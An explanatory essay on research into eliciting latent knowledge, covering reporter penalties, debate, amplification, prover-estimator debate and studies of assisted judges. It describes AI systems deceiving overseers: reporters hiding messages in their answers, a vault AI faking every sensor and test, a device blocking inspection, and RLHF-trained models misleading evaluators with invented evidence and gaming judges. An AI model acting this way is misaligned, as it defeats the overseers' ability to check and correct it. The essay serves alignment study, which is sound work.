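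Entrants in the prize contest proposed training a series of gradually better predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalising only the difference between one reporter and the next, so that the whole dictionary is never penalised at once. Translation may well be the simplest strategy for the first, crude predictor, and after that a small update to the dictionary might always incur a smaller penalty than a switch to simulation. The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor can acquire a completely new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, for example, it might track only cells at first and later start to track moving objects as units. Even if the new method contributes little to the forecast at first, a translator needs a complete new dictionary for it, and adding a human simulator for that part alone may incur a smaller penalty. The reporter would then translate some of the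 predictor's knowledge and simulate a human for the rest.

### Charging for time

A penalty on computation time seems better suited to discouraging a simulator that checks everything. A program that tries every set of five vulnerabilities out of 100 is hardly longer than one that tries them singly, but it has to check 75,287,520 sets instead of 100 vulnerabilities. At a thousandth of a second per set, that takes about 21 hours per question. The predictor may have found the right five without searching, by using a detailed model of the camera to work out the actions' effects. A translator could then look up the result.

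In many cases, the real task is easier than the figure implies. If each of the five vulnerabilities leaves its own trace in the actions, the simulator can test for them one at a time. It needs the long search only when no combination of fewer than five looks suspicious.

If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, the translator could also need a lot of computation, because answering almost any question could mean consulting a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues point out that if exact inference in the human's net were possible, it would take a fixed amount of computation however large the predictor grew, and translation would eventually become the slower method. Exact inference is not possible, so the simulator may also need more and more computation to keep up as the predictor improves. The translator can reuse the predictor's computation, and this advantage could grow with the predictor.

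Their counterexample is that the training questions may be too easy. The simulator only has to do well on those questions, and they may never require a long search. Encrypted messages would make its task impossible, but the predictor can't decrypt them either, so the translator would do no better. Developers would need questions that people can label and the predictor has settled, but that are hard to settle by reasoning from the readings. An operator who has secretly combined five vulnerabilities could supply some of these.

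Even then, translation would have to be a better way for the reporter to save time than any shortcut a simulator might use. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a clever dataset would make this true, and they find this counterexample much more hopeful than their earlier ones.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* discusses this hope. A speed prior is a bias towards functions that run quickly. Another post, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, presents the claim that such a bias should always favour reusing the predictor's work, followed by a rebuttal. According to the rebuttal, the result depends on how well a reporter does for its computation relative to the length of its description, and the human simulator could do best on that measure unless developers adjusted the bias very carefully. A very strong penalty on time would also favour a table of memorised answers, which is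 the fastest reporter but neither translates nor simulates. To rule that out, developers have to penalise length as well, which again puts a reporter that needs a long dictionary at a disadvantage.

### Charging for late information

The simulator also needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last, while a translator can use the predictor's earlier conclusions about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter for all the computation the predictor used to produce the values the reporter reads. The penalty would also cover the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

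A robber might put up a fake screen, take the diamond and leave, and long afterwards the screen might rip in full view of the camera. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. The simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, in case something in it reveals the theft.

A more careful robber reverses the order. He first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and he will then steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will steal it is still uncertain. To save time, a reporter can stop as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is, so here it answers "safe" early. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, training can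 select a reporter that uses it.

Prize entrants suggested other ways to limit what the reporter reads, and the Alignment Research Center found counterexamples to these too. If developers let the reporter choose what to read, it may need to read less to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true. If they fix the selection in advance, the predictor may store its facts in unpredictable places, and an honest reporter may find nothing useful in the selection. Developers could also show many reporters different random selections, in the hope that some can translate the predictor's state but not simulate a human. This is unlikely to work if translation needs far more of the state than simulation does, because almost every selection big enough for a translator will also be big enough for a simulator.

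### Simulators in disguise

The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. Proposals won prizes if they dealt with the counterexamples listed up to that point, and the judges had new counterexamples to the winners.

Several entrants wanted to detect the human simulator by what it contains. Since it must reason the way people do, another model might be able to use its internal activity to predict human behaviour, and developers could penalise any reporter that made this easy. The Alignment Research Center responded with a human simulator that is deliberately obfuscated, so that it computes the same answers in scrambled form. Cryptographers think it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can do anything with it except run it. Milder scrambling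 would defeat the specific tests that entrants proposed.

Scrambling a simulator to disguise it makes the program longer and slower. The counterexample therefore assumes that the original simulator is so much shorter and faster than a translator that it remains so even after scrambling. If the two start out about equal, the added length and running time could favor the honest translator.

Another group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's state, as a translator's do even when the forecast videos are identical. But a reporter can vary its answers this way without making them more accurate. If a human watching the video would put the chance of theft at 10%, the reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and answer "gone" in about one case out of ten, regardless of whether a theft occurred.

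Random answers aren't useful, so some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. The reporter could then hide information in its choice of words. Developers can limit this by allowing only short answers and checking that they are consistent, but these checks can't settle every fact about the world. The reporter might encode its message in claims about the far side of the moon or, more realistically, in claims about whether tampering has occurred when the video doesn't make this clear. The Alignment Research Center counts this as an additional pessimistic assumption, and gave prizes to the proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

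Another idea in the prize results would make the predictor depend on human-style reasoning. Partway through its work, the predictor describes the situation in human concepts to another AI that reasons in those concepts, then uses that helper's output. An honest description should get useful work out of the helper, but a dishonest one might too. For example, if the predictor needs the result of a calculation, it can add to the description an imaginary computer running that calculation in the corner of the vault, and the helper will work out the result in order to predict what happens next.

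### Checking answers against each other

A simulator normally considers each case separately, so its answers may not fit together across cases. In the earlier example, where a harmless-looking step helps to corrupt the camera, the simulator's probabilities imply that tampering and a safe diamond rule each other out more strongly than they do. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising patterns like this. If the reporter doesn't know which other cases people will compare with the current one, it may have to consider a huge number of them, and answering honestly could become the easiest way to stay consistent.

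A simulator could still try to correct the pattern, but it would have to find where the human's expectations about the video are wrong. That would take a lot of computation if it had to run the full predictor many times, but a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's model, running the double-sized model repeatedly takes almost no computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and that there may be a consistency check that gives translation a large advantage.

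### A translator inside the simulator

Since none of these penalties reliably makes honest answers score best, Christiano and colleagues also consider a weaker aim. The best-scoring reporter might give some false answers and still contain a translator, because translating is often the fastest way to get the information it needs. The hurried reporter in the careful robber's case may be like this. To find arguments that the diamond is safe, it has to identify which parts of the predictor's state are about the diamond. Its answer goes wrong because its other rule lets it stop once people are sure to be fooled.

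If developers knew that rule, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with it and then discard the rule, but they usually won't know it. Christiano and colleagues hope to solve this problem with imitative generalisation, a method that searches for information people can use to make good predictions. A human with AI help would take the reporter's place in training, and the search would look for whatever information helped that human score well. It might find both a translator and a collection of shortcuts. When people later wanted true answers, the same human could use the translator and ignore the shortcuts.

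They think it is plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would make a typical bad reporter work this way. The method also needs the translator in a form that people can use, and finding that may be harder than training a network that has the translator hidden inside it.

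## Giving the human AI help and new concepts

The transistor attack gets past any reporter that reasons only with concepts people already have. The obvious remedy is to teach people the missing concepts. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. Ordinary science might be far too slow to keep up with what a predictor learns, so they imagine AI assistants speeding it up. Under this version of the counterfactual observation standard, the right answer is what people would conclude after as much assisted science as the developers can manage.

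### Debate and amplification

Assistants that know more than the people they help could mislead them, so developers need a way to train them using work that people can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems debate a question. They take turns making short statements, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the vault example, one system might claim that the diamond is safe, and the other might point to a step in the plan that overwrites the camera's memory. The human then has to check only that step instead of the whole plan.

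Iterated amplification builds a judgement out of answers to smaller questions. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, explained the procedure on the podcast AXRP (2021). A person answers small questions, and a model learns to imitate them. The person then takes on a larger question, passes parts of it to the model and combines the results. A new model learns to imitate this whole team, and the cycle repeats with that model. If each person who splits a question passes on ten parts, the sixth model imitates a team in which 100,000 people answer the smallest questions.

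A reporter trained this way would be a better human simulator by design, because it is trained only to imitate people. It could still give true answers, provided that such a large team could work out what the predictor has inferred.

Either method might deal with the transistor attack. An operator learns from the assistants how the attack works, carries it out in a training case and labels the result "gone". A reporter that reasons only with the old concepts answers "safe" in that case and loses reward.

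### Knowledge that is cheaper to learn than to explain

Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that these methods produce assistants that honestly describe their findings as well as they can, but not that the assistants will find everything the predictor has found. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a neural network to reduce its error, while scientists learn through arguments and experiments that they understand. There is no particular reason why the two processes should produce the same knowledge for the same effort.

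Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might cost much less than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds the way it does. In that case, the best predictions in biology could come from networks that nobody understands.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, because developers would have a strong incentive to do without honesty if it required much more. The assistants can therefore use only a limited amount of computation, and there is some best human-understandable model of the world that they can build with it. The troublesome reporter does the best inference it can in that model. Its answers match the labels because the people who supply the labels use the same model.

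| Knowledge that the attack relies on | Best inference with the original concepts | Best inference with the concepts that assisted science can supply | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already have it | "gone" | "gone" | "gone" |
| Assistants can teach it within the budget | "safe" | "gone" | "gone" |
| Only the predictor has it | "safe" | "safe" | "gone" |

The argument needs only the weak premise that gradient descent can learn something that is useful for tampering and that assistants cannot explain with similar resources. The premise would hold even if most knowledge were easy to explain.

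*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives one reason to believe it. A computation can be short in a form an AI can judge, but making every step simple enough for a person to judge may lengthen it so much that even the AI could not produce the full version. If this squared the number of steps, for example, a million steps would become a trillion.

The builder can challenge the premise by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would defeat the counterexample if true. But they don't see how the builder would prove it, because whenever the builder asks whether some experiment would reveal the fact, the breaker can say no. The breaker's freedom to say no makes the counterexample hard to refute, but it's also a reason not to treat the counterexample as a forecast.

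A narrower reply is that people might need gradient descent only for self-contained subjects, such as the behaviour of transistors, and could keep their general picture of the world. Christiano and colleagues do not rely on this because they are preparing for the worst case, in which AI systems quickly form broad and incomprehensible models of everything. But they expect that if the AI modelled physics in terms of vibrating strings while people modelled it in terms of particles, science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up with gradient descent.

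Developers could also exceed the computation budget. If explaining what the predictor knows took 100 times as much computation as training it, the counterexample would rule out methods that stay within the budget, but a developer willing to use that much could still get correct labels.

### Adopting the best model outright

If gradient descent is so good at finding models of the world, people could use it to improve their own. Imitative generalisation, which came up earlier as a way to find a translator inside a bad reporter, applies this idea to human knowledge in general. According to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, the purpose is to give overseers access to everything the model knows, since otherwise the model could suggest plans that look good to them but have serious consequences they can't foresee. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the method has three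 parts:

1. Define a space of possible changes to the human's Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts a human, with AI assistants, would make after adopting a given change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that the human considers improbable.

The search doesn't require anyone to discover the change by experiment, so it may find knowledge that assisted science would miss. A human who has adopted the change it selects then operates the vault and labels the results. The reporter that was limited to what assisted science discovers now gets some of those labels wrong.

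The search is meant to add an account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But it scores changes mainly by how well they forecast the video, and the net that forecasts best may have no variable for a diamond or a robber. This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts the AI uses to model the world and those humans use. The human can then forecast every pixel without being able to tell whether the diamond is safe.

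The search could also keep the familiar labels but change what they refer to. Suppose the variable called "diamond" ends up tracking a bright patch in the camera image because that improves the forecast. A person using the new net would then answer "safe" whenever the patch was there, and might never notice that the word's meaning had changed. The penalty on improbable changes discourages this, since people should find a world without diamonds hard to believe, but a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh the penalty.

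An AI's concepts might not match ours because it thinks only in atoms, or because it predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which the AI's internal structure doesn't match any concept a person would recognise. They note that researchers can recognise some of the computations inside large language models, but there are many they can't.

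People would at least have the successful net to study, which might help a great deal. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules on its own. With the code and a way to watch it run, people might find out in a few years which parts correspond to everyday objects, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they saw it.

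A standard that refers to what people would conclude after years of studying the net might satisfy someone who wants only a definition of the correct answer, even if nobody ever carried out the study. To train a reporter, though, developers need actual labels or some other way to score it, and Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence in any net they might receive. Without that description, they still have a net that predicts well and no reliable way to get answers from it about the diamond.

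*ELK Proposal* tries to make the AI find the correspondence for itself. Partway through its forecast, the predictor has to hand its work to a simulated human, who thinks about it for a while and hands it back. An encoder turns the predictor's state into the human's beliefs. Since the human thinks best with accurate information, the hope is that translating honestly will improve the forecast. Training randomizes when the handover happens, so the encoder can't be honest while the human is helping and then deceptive when someone asks a question.

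Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, found a counterexample. The encoder could work out what imaginary extra cameras would show and give those pictures to the simulated human. In the training cases, the pictures are informative, so they help the human reason to the right answers. But when a plan would also fool the imaginary cameras, the human sees a diamond even though the predictor has information that it is missing. The AI has built a better human simulator because that was a good way to help the human. *ELK Proposal* estimates a 90% chance that every simple design has at least one such counterexample.

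### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate has a further weakness if the assistants are not honest. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for these obfuscated arguments, and thought the problem might also limit amplification, which breaks questions down in a similar way.

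*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. A quick test shows that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range in which the smaller factor must lie into ten intervals, and says that each interval is free of factors. Both debaters know that one of these ten statements is false, but neither can tell which, so the honest debater has to guess which one to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides that interval into ten more. After a few rounds, the honest debater is almost certainly challenging a true statement, and the judge sees the challenge fail.

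Their remedy changes what the honest side has to do. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to claims. The debate then runs as follows:

1. The estimator gives a probability for the original claim.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
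3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply that the original probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points and the estimator loses as many.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that claim.
5. At the last level, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

In the example with primes, the estimator can give each of the ten statements a 90% probability and still be certain that one is false. Suppose for simplicity that the next step settles whether the chosen statement is true. If p is the estimator's probability, a prover that says "too low" scores 1 − p when the statement is true and −p when it is false. A prover that chooses a statement at random gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero, so it would have to know where the factor was to average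 more than zero.

An honest prover can count on winning only under two assumptions. First, the prover must have an available strategy that answers all the subclaims correctly for nearly all questions. Second, the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims produce only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so a 2% chance of error in each study means at most an 8% chance that the majority verdict is wrong. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability, which had led to an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

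Under these assumptions, the honest prover has an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the breakdown. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096, which could be a weak training signal. If the argument isn't stable, the estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from benefiting, using computation comparable to the prover's up to a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten.

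The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting claims. A true claim loses if every argument for it is too delicate or includes subclaims the prover can't answer. That may be acceptable in the vault example if the prover has to argue that the diamond is safe, although people would reject some good plans.

The theorem covers only questions that have a proof people could check step by step, given enough time. It offers a less laborious way to reach the judgement that such a proof would support. If the predictor detects a theft through facts that have no such proof, the theorem doesn't apply, and the assisted judgement J_b(q, o_b(z)) can still differ from the translator's answer T(q, z).

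### How accurate assisted judges are

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 507 non-experts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each question offered a true and a false statement about one of ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words.

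| What the participants did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then voted | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then took a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |

A single debate and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. Debate looks better than consultancy here, though the debate group began ten points lower and had more room to improve. Discussion added nothing to the gains from reading the debate.

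These would be poor training labels. Even the weighted vote was wrong about 35% of the time. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose to 75%, but they had to discard more than 70% of the data. Some of the errors are probably predictable from people's existing false beliefs, so these labels would favour a human simulator over a translator.

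*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream or sceptical views, debate improved accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%. The study also used language models as judges and told them to take on the background and beliefs of particular kinds of people. With debate, these models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. A model playing the part of a human can therefore be more accurate than the human, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a reporter is a translator.

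Other results with machine judges are less encouraging. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading the debates that Carro and colleagues used, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Help also has to let the judge do better than they would by simply trusting the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people who could see the output of a system they knew was usually right, and concludes that giving them useful help is difficult. One motive for the research was to find out how the best judges work and train models to imitate them. Success would give developers better feedback, but the trained model would still be imitating a good judge.

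In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. A strong language model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy with no critic. They scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

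Debate raised the score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for three of the five pairs of models, although the gain for one pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. For the other two pairs, the changes were 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, judges had done their own checking in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

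In the three successful pairs, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's. The help seems to have worked mainly by passing on the critic's verdict. If that also holds for the vault, the labels will be about as good as the critic's account of what happened, and developers will still need a critic that reports what it knows. Elasky and colleagues measured only the quality of the labels. They did not train any models on them, and they warn that better labels may not lead to better models.

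### Training on assisted judgements

The closest evidence on training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems in three versions. The first two used the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward, and used the true answers only to measure the results. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, which got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The third version used the true answers as the reward.

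| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. It made a bigger difference later in training, when the model without it learned to win the judge's approval for wrong solutions, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. The developers had to limit the length of the critiques because the critic learned to win with long ones in early trials.

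When the judge solved similar problems alone, it got 66.7% right, so the trained model did more than copy answers the judge could have produced. This is encouraging for training on assisted judgements, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its solutions. The model may have learned to solve the problems, or to produce solutions that would survive the critic and convince the judge. In mathematics, the easiest way to survive criticism is often to be right, so a model that had learned either would give much the same answers. Kenton and colleagues checked only the final answers, and say they do not fully understand why the critic kept the judge accurate.

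In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic in two ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect, but when it was trained to bring the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

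## Cases where better-placed humans still reach the wrong answer

People with more sensors, time and help are usually more accurate, but the Alignment Research Center's writings include three cases where they would still go wrong: tiny machines that fake the result of every test, an advertisement that changes what a person wants, and a change in the air that slowly impairs everyone's reasoning. The machines make people wrong about a plain fact. The advertisement and the air change the people themselves, so giving them more time can make their answers worse.

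### Machines that fake every test

In one of the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples, the vault's AI secretly builds many tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes that look the same on the outside. If someone breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk. Good enough machinery could reproduce the results of almost any experiment.

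Suppose the diamond has been swapped and someone asks whether it is still on its pedestal. The better human simulator forecasts every sensor reading and the result of every test people might run. These all match what a real diamond would produce, so the simulated human believes the diamond is there and the reporter answers "safe". The direct translator answers "gone", because the predictor has to represent the swap to forecast the faked results.

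Extra sensors don't help, because the machines fake their readings too, and a perfect Predict+ would forecast the faked readings. Extra time doesn't help either, because people would spend it studying false evidence. An assistant that honestly described what the predictor represents would settle the question, but getting that honest description is the problem people are trying to solve.

The translator's answer is definite. Christiano and colleagues discuss a chair that someone replaces with a copy, one tiny piece at a time. People might disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

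People could also ask a second AI to design an experiment that would expose the fakes, perhaps by walking them through building an X-ray machine. But the first AI may have tampered with the equipment that records or carries out the experiment. People might try to avoid this by using the same sensors and actuators that the first AI relies on, since corrupting them would handicap it too. By then, however, it may have built other tools, or it may hide the information it needs in the fine detail of an innocent-looking video.

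An experiment can also introduce tampering and then show people convincing signs that something is wrong. If this is possible in any room, those signs don't show that the room was tampered with before the experiment. They could still be useful if exposing old tampering took fewer steps than faking the signs from scratch, but a formula from the Alignment Research Center shows how this could fail. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to expose. A simple attempt of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose. An attempt of 3,100 steps takes 300, which is more than the 200 needed to tamper with an untouched room, so the most thoroughly faked room could look the least suspicious.

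People might also try to catch the plan halfway, or to find a nearly identical plan whose tampering is visible. An AI could prevent this by first installing a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. If people change one action to see what happens, the AI stops and no tampering occurs. All of this assumes that people see nothing suspicious in a plan that builds an army of machines, which is a strong assumption about the planner's skill.

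### Deferring to future selves

The advertisement case comes from a different use of human judgement. Some plans have consequences that nobody today can evaluate. To decide whether an alien form of life matters morally, for example, people might need concepts they don't yet have. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI could leave such questions to the people we will become, an approach they call indirect normativity. In outline, it works like this:

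1. A person looks at the possible people who might exist tomorrow under the AI's various plans, and picks the one whose decisions they would trust most. This is usually a version of themselves.
2. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn, and repeats the step many times.
3. The AI chooses its action according to how much the last person in the chain would like the result.

Each choice is local, so someone might prefer the version of themselves who had dinner to the one who went hungry without knowing anything about the far future. The AI mainly has to keep people safe, gain resources they can use later, and wait for them to decide, so it doesn't need to predict in detail what people in the far future will want.

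This approach applies the counterfactual observation standard to values, with years of growth as the better condition. It depends on each person in the chain choosing well, and small mistakes could add up. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take it in ordinary life, when their choices shape who they become.

### The advertisement

In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, that person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. The person is sincere, and nobody who examines those five years of thought can find where it went wrong.

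Suppose the question is whether it would be good to fill the world with paperclips. A human simulator that models a person today answers "no", but a better one that gives the same person five more years answers "yes". The extra time made the answer worse because it allowed an advertisement to persuade the person.

The direct translator's correct answer is less clear. A predictor's state can determine where a diamond is, but it may not determine what is good. The translator can answer related questions of fact, but only if someone thinks to ask them. For example, it can report whether the person watched the advertisement. If the predictor has modeled the advertisement's effect, the translator might also report that the person would probably not have wanted paperclips after watching a different one.

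Christiano and colleagues don't require the reporter to give a warning here. They want answers to questions that already make sense to people, and they allow a reporter to call an event random if people have no concepts for its cause. For example, when Alice asks Bob for a random number, he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have affected a neuron. The reporter may call this random, as people would anyway. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts and makes him say "Paris" when Alice asks for the capital of France, the reporter must not claim that he learned the answer at school. The advertisement's effect is more like the "7", since people have no detailed account of how a short film changes someone's values years later.

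The proposed remedy relies on this kind of manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Before watching, the person had no strong preference among the many advertisements they might have seen. The AI can therefore consider all the futures that looked equally good beforehand and go by what most of the person's future selves think. If only one of 1,000 possible advertisements made the person love paperclips, 99.9% of those future selves would reject the paperclip world. The AI could protect the person without knowing how the advertisement worked, or even that manipulation had occurred.

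The average has to include advertisements that the marketer could have chosen but didn't. If the AI weighted each future by its actual probability, the paperclip advertisement might get nearly all the weight, because the marketer was almost certain to choose it. An AI can compare its own possible actions fairly easily, but working out what someone else might have done instead is much harder. The AI may also know that an adversary exists without being able to list the adversary's options. Christiano and colleagues hope that whatever rough reasoning the AI uses to predict the adversary will also work for these alternatives, but they think this is far from certain.

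The AI itself could also manipulate people, since making them easy to please may take less work than getting them what they want. To remove that incentive, Christiano and colleagues propose that people from one possible future judge a different one. An AI then couldn't raise a future's score by making the people in it love paperclips.

### The altered atmosphere

Suppose that human reasoning depends on the air having roughly its present composition and pressure. A slight change does no obvious harm, but over a long time people's thinking goes wrong, though nobody planned this. By the time the effects are large, they are too subtle and too far from present experience for an outside observer to recognise.

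A better human simulator that gives people a long time in the altered air reports whatever they end up believing. If asked whether people's reasoning is still sound, it may well answer "yes". The direct translator can report that the air has changed if the predictor represents that change. As with the advertisement, it may have no clear answer to whether people's new values are mistaken.

Averaging the future selves' views fails if the AI considers 1,000 possible atmospheres and people stay sane in only one of them, because nearly all the future selves will share the impaired view.

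| Case | Futures compared | Most common conclusion | Is it the right one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 1,000 advertisements, one of them manipulative | Paperclips are not worth it | Yes |
| Atmosphere | 1,000 mixtures of air, one of them healthy | Whatever impaired people come to believe | No |

In both cases, people in one future reach a different answer from people in the other 999. The average can't show whether that future is unusual because someone manipulated it or because it is the only one where people can think clearly.

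Christiano and colleagues propose to keep the average as a starting point and let certain arguments override it. The main argument is that a situation resembles the conditions people are adapted to. Ordinary air passes this test, even if most other mixtures of gases would lead people to different conclusions. They don't simply favour whatever would happen by default, because the default may include a marketer's advertisement. The AI doesn't have to know why a particular mixture is harmful, as long as it can recognise unfamiliar conditions and introduce them slowly. They expect fairly simple caution to be enough because there is no intelligent adversary, and they see the problem as a general challenge of technological change more than one of AI alignment.

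The advertisement and the atmosphere mainly concern how people judge what is good, and the narrow version of ELK does not require a reporter to flag either of them. A reporter does fail, however, if it says "safe" after the machines have replaced the diamond. The advertisement and the atmosphere still count against the idea that more thinking time always makes someone a better judge. The bad air could also make people careless about plain facts, such as whether a diamond is missing.

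### Random and shared error

Some human mistakes, unlike these, are random. A judge may misread a number or lose concentration, and someone else will probably not slip in the same place. Random errors tend to cancel out when many people answer or one person checks the work again. A shared error pushes most judges in the same direction, perhaps because they all hold the same false belief. Someone can also cause a shared error by choosing what the judges see.

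Suppose that n people estimate a quantity and we average their answers. If all of them share a bias β and their independent random errors have variance σ², then

expected squared error of the average = β² + σ²/n.

With a bias of 10 points and a random error of 20 points, one judge has an expected squared error of 100 + 400 = 500. Averaging a hundred judges with the same bias and independent random errors reduces this to 104, but adding more judges can't reduce it below 100. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also distinguishes random from systematic error. In a debate, random error can be overcome by asking the human enough times, but avoiding a systematic error requires asking different questions.

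Shared errors are also the ones that a human simulator can copy and a planner can exploit.

### Evaluators who got worse

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people would rate highly. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The rewards for the passage questions came from models trained on human judgements of either answers to such questions or chatbot replies in general. Programs earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests.

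| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after | Evaluators who got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Passages, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Training hardly improved the models' own accuracy. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the passages before and after training, and their average time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote.

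Most evaluators got worse in the same direction, so adding evaluators could also make the result worse. Suppose, for simplicity, that each evaluator independently approves a wrong answer with the probability in the first row. Before training, a majority of five would approve 33% of the wrong answers, compared with 41% for one person. After training, the majority would approve 77%, compared with 65% for one person.

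More time might have helped, though. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the passage questions, so people can answer these questions, at least when they aren't shown a model's arguments for the wrong answer.

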